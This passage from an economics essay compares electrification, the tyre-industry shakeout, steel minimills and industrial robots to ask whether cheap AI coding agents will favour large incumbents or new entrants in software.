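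Lack of cheap electricity may explain more of the delay in productivity gains than slow reorganisation does. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared energy-intensive industries with those that used little energy, both near hydropower plants and far from them. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity in the energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900, and their workforces and equipment changed within ten years. The gains were slow to appear in national figures because most places did not yet have cheap power. By this account, firms can reorganise quickly when the technology is worth having.

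Electricity raised both output and employment where firms had been small, but where firms had been large, it raised productivity without raising employment. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms widened their margins instead of selling much more because their customers were less sensitive to price. An established firm could likewise respond to AI by keeping its prices unchanged and making more profit, but only while no entrant undercuts it.

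### How a rush of tyre makers ended in a shakeout

Cheap entry can also be the first stage of concentration. The United States had about 275 tyre makers in 1922 and only about 50 by the mid-1930s, a mass exit that economists call a shakeout. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald attribute it to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-blending machine invented in 1916, which raised the scale at which a tyre factory was most efficient. The number of cars sold does not seem to explain the shakeout.

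In the model, an innovation attracts firms that hope to master it, and those that fail eventually leave. No firm is large enough to set the price. A simplified version with invented figures shows how the same innovation can cause both the rush of new firms and the later shakeout.

Suppose a small firm makes 10,000 tyres a year for $9 each, and its owner could earn $20,000 a year doing something else. Firms enter until the price is $11, at which a small firm also earns $20,000. Customers buy 2 million tyres at that price, so there is room for 200 firms.

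Then somebody invents the mixer. A firm that masters it can make 100,000 tyres a year for $8.80 each, but a small firm has only a 1% chance of mastering it in any year. Let w be what the owner could earn elsewhere, h the yearly chance of success and r the interest rate. Staying in the industry is just worthwhile when

small firm's profit + (h / r) × (large firm's profit − w) = w

At a price of $10, a small firm makes a profit of $10,000 and a large one $120,000. With h at 1% and r at 10%, the chance of success is worth 0.1 × $100,000, or $10,000 a year. Together with the small firm's profit, that comes to $20,000, so new firms enter until the price falls to $10. If customers buy 3 million tyres at that price, 300 firms can now survive.

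Each time a firm masters the mixer, it makes 90,000 more tyres. Nine small firms must then leave the market for the price to stay at $10. Once 30 firms have mastered it, they supply the whole market.

| Stage | Small firms | Large firms | Price | Largest firm's market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mixer | 200 | 0 | $11 | 0.5% |
| Just after its invention | 300 | 0 | $10 | 0.3% |
| Seven years later | about 150 | about 15 | $10 | 3.3% |
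| End of the shakeout | 0 | 30 | $10 | 3.3% |

Just after the invention, there were 50% more firms than before, and they sold at lower prices. The new firms entered because being large was about to become profitable, though their arrival could be mistaken for a sign that size no longer mattered. Entering was a reasonable risk, but most of them failed.

If AI only makes software cheaper to build, the additional firms can stay, as in the Cournot model. But if a later advance favours large firms, for example by letting thousands of agents work together without much loss, a shakeout could follow today's rise in the number of start-ups.

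The model gives every small firm the same chance of success, so it does not predict whether old or new firms survive. Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons found in 2000 that in the real industry, early entrants were more likely to survive the shakeout than latecomers, and larger firms more likely than smaller ones.

The mixer may also have played a smaller part in the exits. They began in earnest about six years after its invention, which is consistent with slow adoption but also with other causes. *The Life Cycle of a Competitive Industry* notes that the industry had other major inventions, none of which seems to have raised the efficient scale enough to cause another shakeout. In *The Life Cycle of U.S. Tire Industry*, Carree and Thurik explain the same exits without relying on any single invention. In their model, firms' costs fall as they gain experience, and continued entry adds to the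 competition. Profit margins shrink until fewer firms want to enter and more want to leave. If they are right, a shakeout in software could happen without a technical advance that favours large firms.

### Small steel mills took the market one product at a time

In steel, the new technology worked well on a small scale and kept working well on that scale. The older, integrated mills make iron from ore and coke in a blast furnace and turn it into steel in a second furnace. A minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace instead. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2015) traces the effects of minimills' spread, using census records of American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. The average integrated plant shipped $647 million of steel a year and the average minimill $153 million, in 1997 dollars.

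Minimills began with the simplest products. Their steel was good enough for the bars that reinforce concrete but not for the thin sheet used in cars. They made 24% of hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40% in 1982, 68% in 1997 and 81% in 2002. Their share of steel ingots rose from 27% in 1977 to 59% in 1997. Electric furnaces could make some kinds of sheet from the mid-1980s, but minimills still had only about 15% of that market in 1997, and their share grew substantially only after that.

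Integrated producers had about two decades' warning before minimills became serious rivals in sheet steel. They could not use that time to convert their mills, because a plant built around a blast furnace cannot become a minimill. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that integrated plants closed specifically in the product lines where they competed with minimills.

Over the whole period, minimills were about 7.5% more productive than integrated plants after allowing for differences in prices, but by 2002 the two were equal on average. The integrated plants' average rose because the worst ones closed and the better ones took over their output. Individual plants improved little. For example, if two plants with productivity of 90 and 110 make the same amount, their average is 100. Closing the first raises the average to 110 without any improvement in the second.

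The minimills lost their lead in productivity but kept the market share they had won. Markups in the industry fell by half over 40 years, and Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that buyers gained $9 billion to $11 billion a year from lower markups and higher productivity together.

A large workforce gave steel companies no lasting protection. Between 1960 and 2000, the industry's annual output fell from 130 million to 110 million tons while its workforce fell from 500,000 to 100,000, so output per worker rose from 260 to 1,100 tons. Minimills account for almost half of the growth in overall productivity, counting both the output they took from older plants and their own improvement.

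These figures are for individual plants, but a company can own many. Minimills ended the advantage of having a very large plant, but not the advantage of being a large company. Nucor built one minimill after another and became the largest steelmaker in the United States.

The Photoshop clone in the AI-written ArtCraft suite does basic editing well but professional work badly, just as early minimills made bars but not sheet. If such software keeps improving, what happened in the bar market gives some idea of what could follow. But Adobe differs from an integrated steelmaker in an important way, because its engineers can use the same coding agents on its existing products.

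### Robots helped the firms that were already ahead

Industrial robots weld, assemble and move parts, which factory workers used to do. Unlike the electric motor, robots have spread mainly among large firms. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, covers 55,390 French manufacturers. Between 2010 and 2015, 598 firms, about 1%, adopted robots, but they had 20% of all manufacturing employment. The average adopter therefore had about 23 times as many employees as the average non-adopter.

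Firms that adopted robots produced more and became more productive. They also hired more people, although production workers made up a smaller share of their staff and wages a smaller share of their output. Their competitors lost more jobs than the adopters added, so more robots in an industry went together with fewer jobs overall.

In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found much the same among Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. Firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to buy robots. Within four years, robots raised the buyers' output by 20% to 25% and their employment by about 10%. If a firm with 10% of its market increased its output by 25% and its rivals' output didn't change, its share would rise to 12.2%.

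The lead also lasted. Spanish firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their staff by more than 50% from then until 2016, while firms without robots cut theirs by more than 20%. Some of this difference probably reflects better management at the firms with robots. The four-year estimates account for this better, because they compare adopters with firms that had been similar before adoption.

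These results also matter for interpreting studies of AI, because a comparison between firms that use AI and firms that do not could show a large difference even if total output had not risen. For example, if an adopter grows by 10% entirely by taking business from an equally large rival, the rival shrinks by 10% and the adopter ends up 22% larger, although the two together produce no more than before. Such a difference would be good evidence of a shift in market share, but poor evidence of a productivity gain across the economy.

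A manufacturer has to buy a robot, program it and rearrange the production line around it before using it, which is worthwhile only if the manufacturer produces enough of the same part. A firm can rent AI without a similar upfront investment, but it needs one to build AI agents into the work of the whole company.

### What decided who kept the market

| | Electric motors | Rubber mixer | Minimills | Robots |
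|---|---|---|---|---|
| What became cheaper | power in small amounts | making tyres on a large scale | making steel in small plants | repetitive factory work |
| Who adopted first | small users of power and mills near hydropower | the few firms that mastered it | newly built plants | large, productive firms |
| How long the lead lasted | until other factories converted, by about 1930 | for good, among the survivors | productivity lead gone by 2002, market share kept | nearly 20 years or more in Spain |
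| Who held the market | smaller factories, but ever larger corporations | a few large firms | minimills in bars, integrated mills in most sheet until the late 1990s | adopters, at their rivals' expense |

Steel is the only one of the four cases in which large plants permanently lost their advantage. The new method remained efficient on a small scale, and owners could not convert their old plants to it. Only the first condition held for electric motors, because factory owners could take down the shafts and rearrange the machines, as large firms eventually did. Neither condition held for tyres or robots, where the new technology favoured large producers from the start or soon after.

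Rented AI meets the first condition at least in part, because a team of four can use it as well as a team of four thousand. Whether it meets the second depends on what counts as the old plant. An incumbent's code is easier to convert than a blast furnace, and O'Toole's experience with the database rqlite suggests that agents can improve it quickly. The incumbent's departments, approval rules and promises to existing customers are more like the shafts and belts in the old factories, because the firm can replace them but has to keep operating while it does so.

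This rule is weak because it is drawn from only four episodes, and both conditions held in just one of them. The choice of episodes weakens it further, because economists tend to study industries where something remarkable happened. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* describes tyres as a particularly dramatic case, and few American industries raised their productivity as fast as steel.

Suppose 10 of every 100 new technologies overturn an industry's leaders. If economists study 8 of those 10 and 8 of the other 90, half of the published cases will describe an upheaval, five times the true rate. Readers would then expect AI to overturn more industries than the full record justifies.

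Broader samples reduce this problem somewhat. In 1982 Michael Gort and Klepper traced 46 new products and found that a rush of entry followed by heavy exit was common, so tyres were an extreme case of this pattern. The studies of electricity and robots cover thousands of ordinary manufacturers, and neither technology drove large firms out of their markets.
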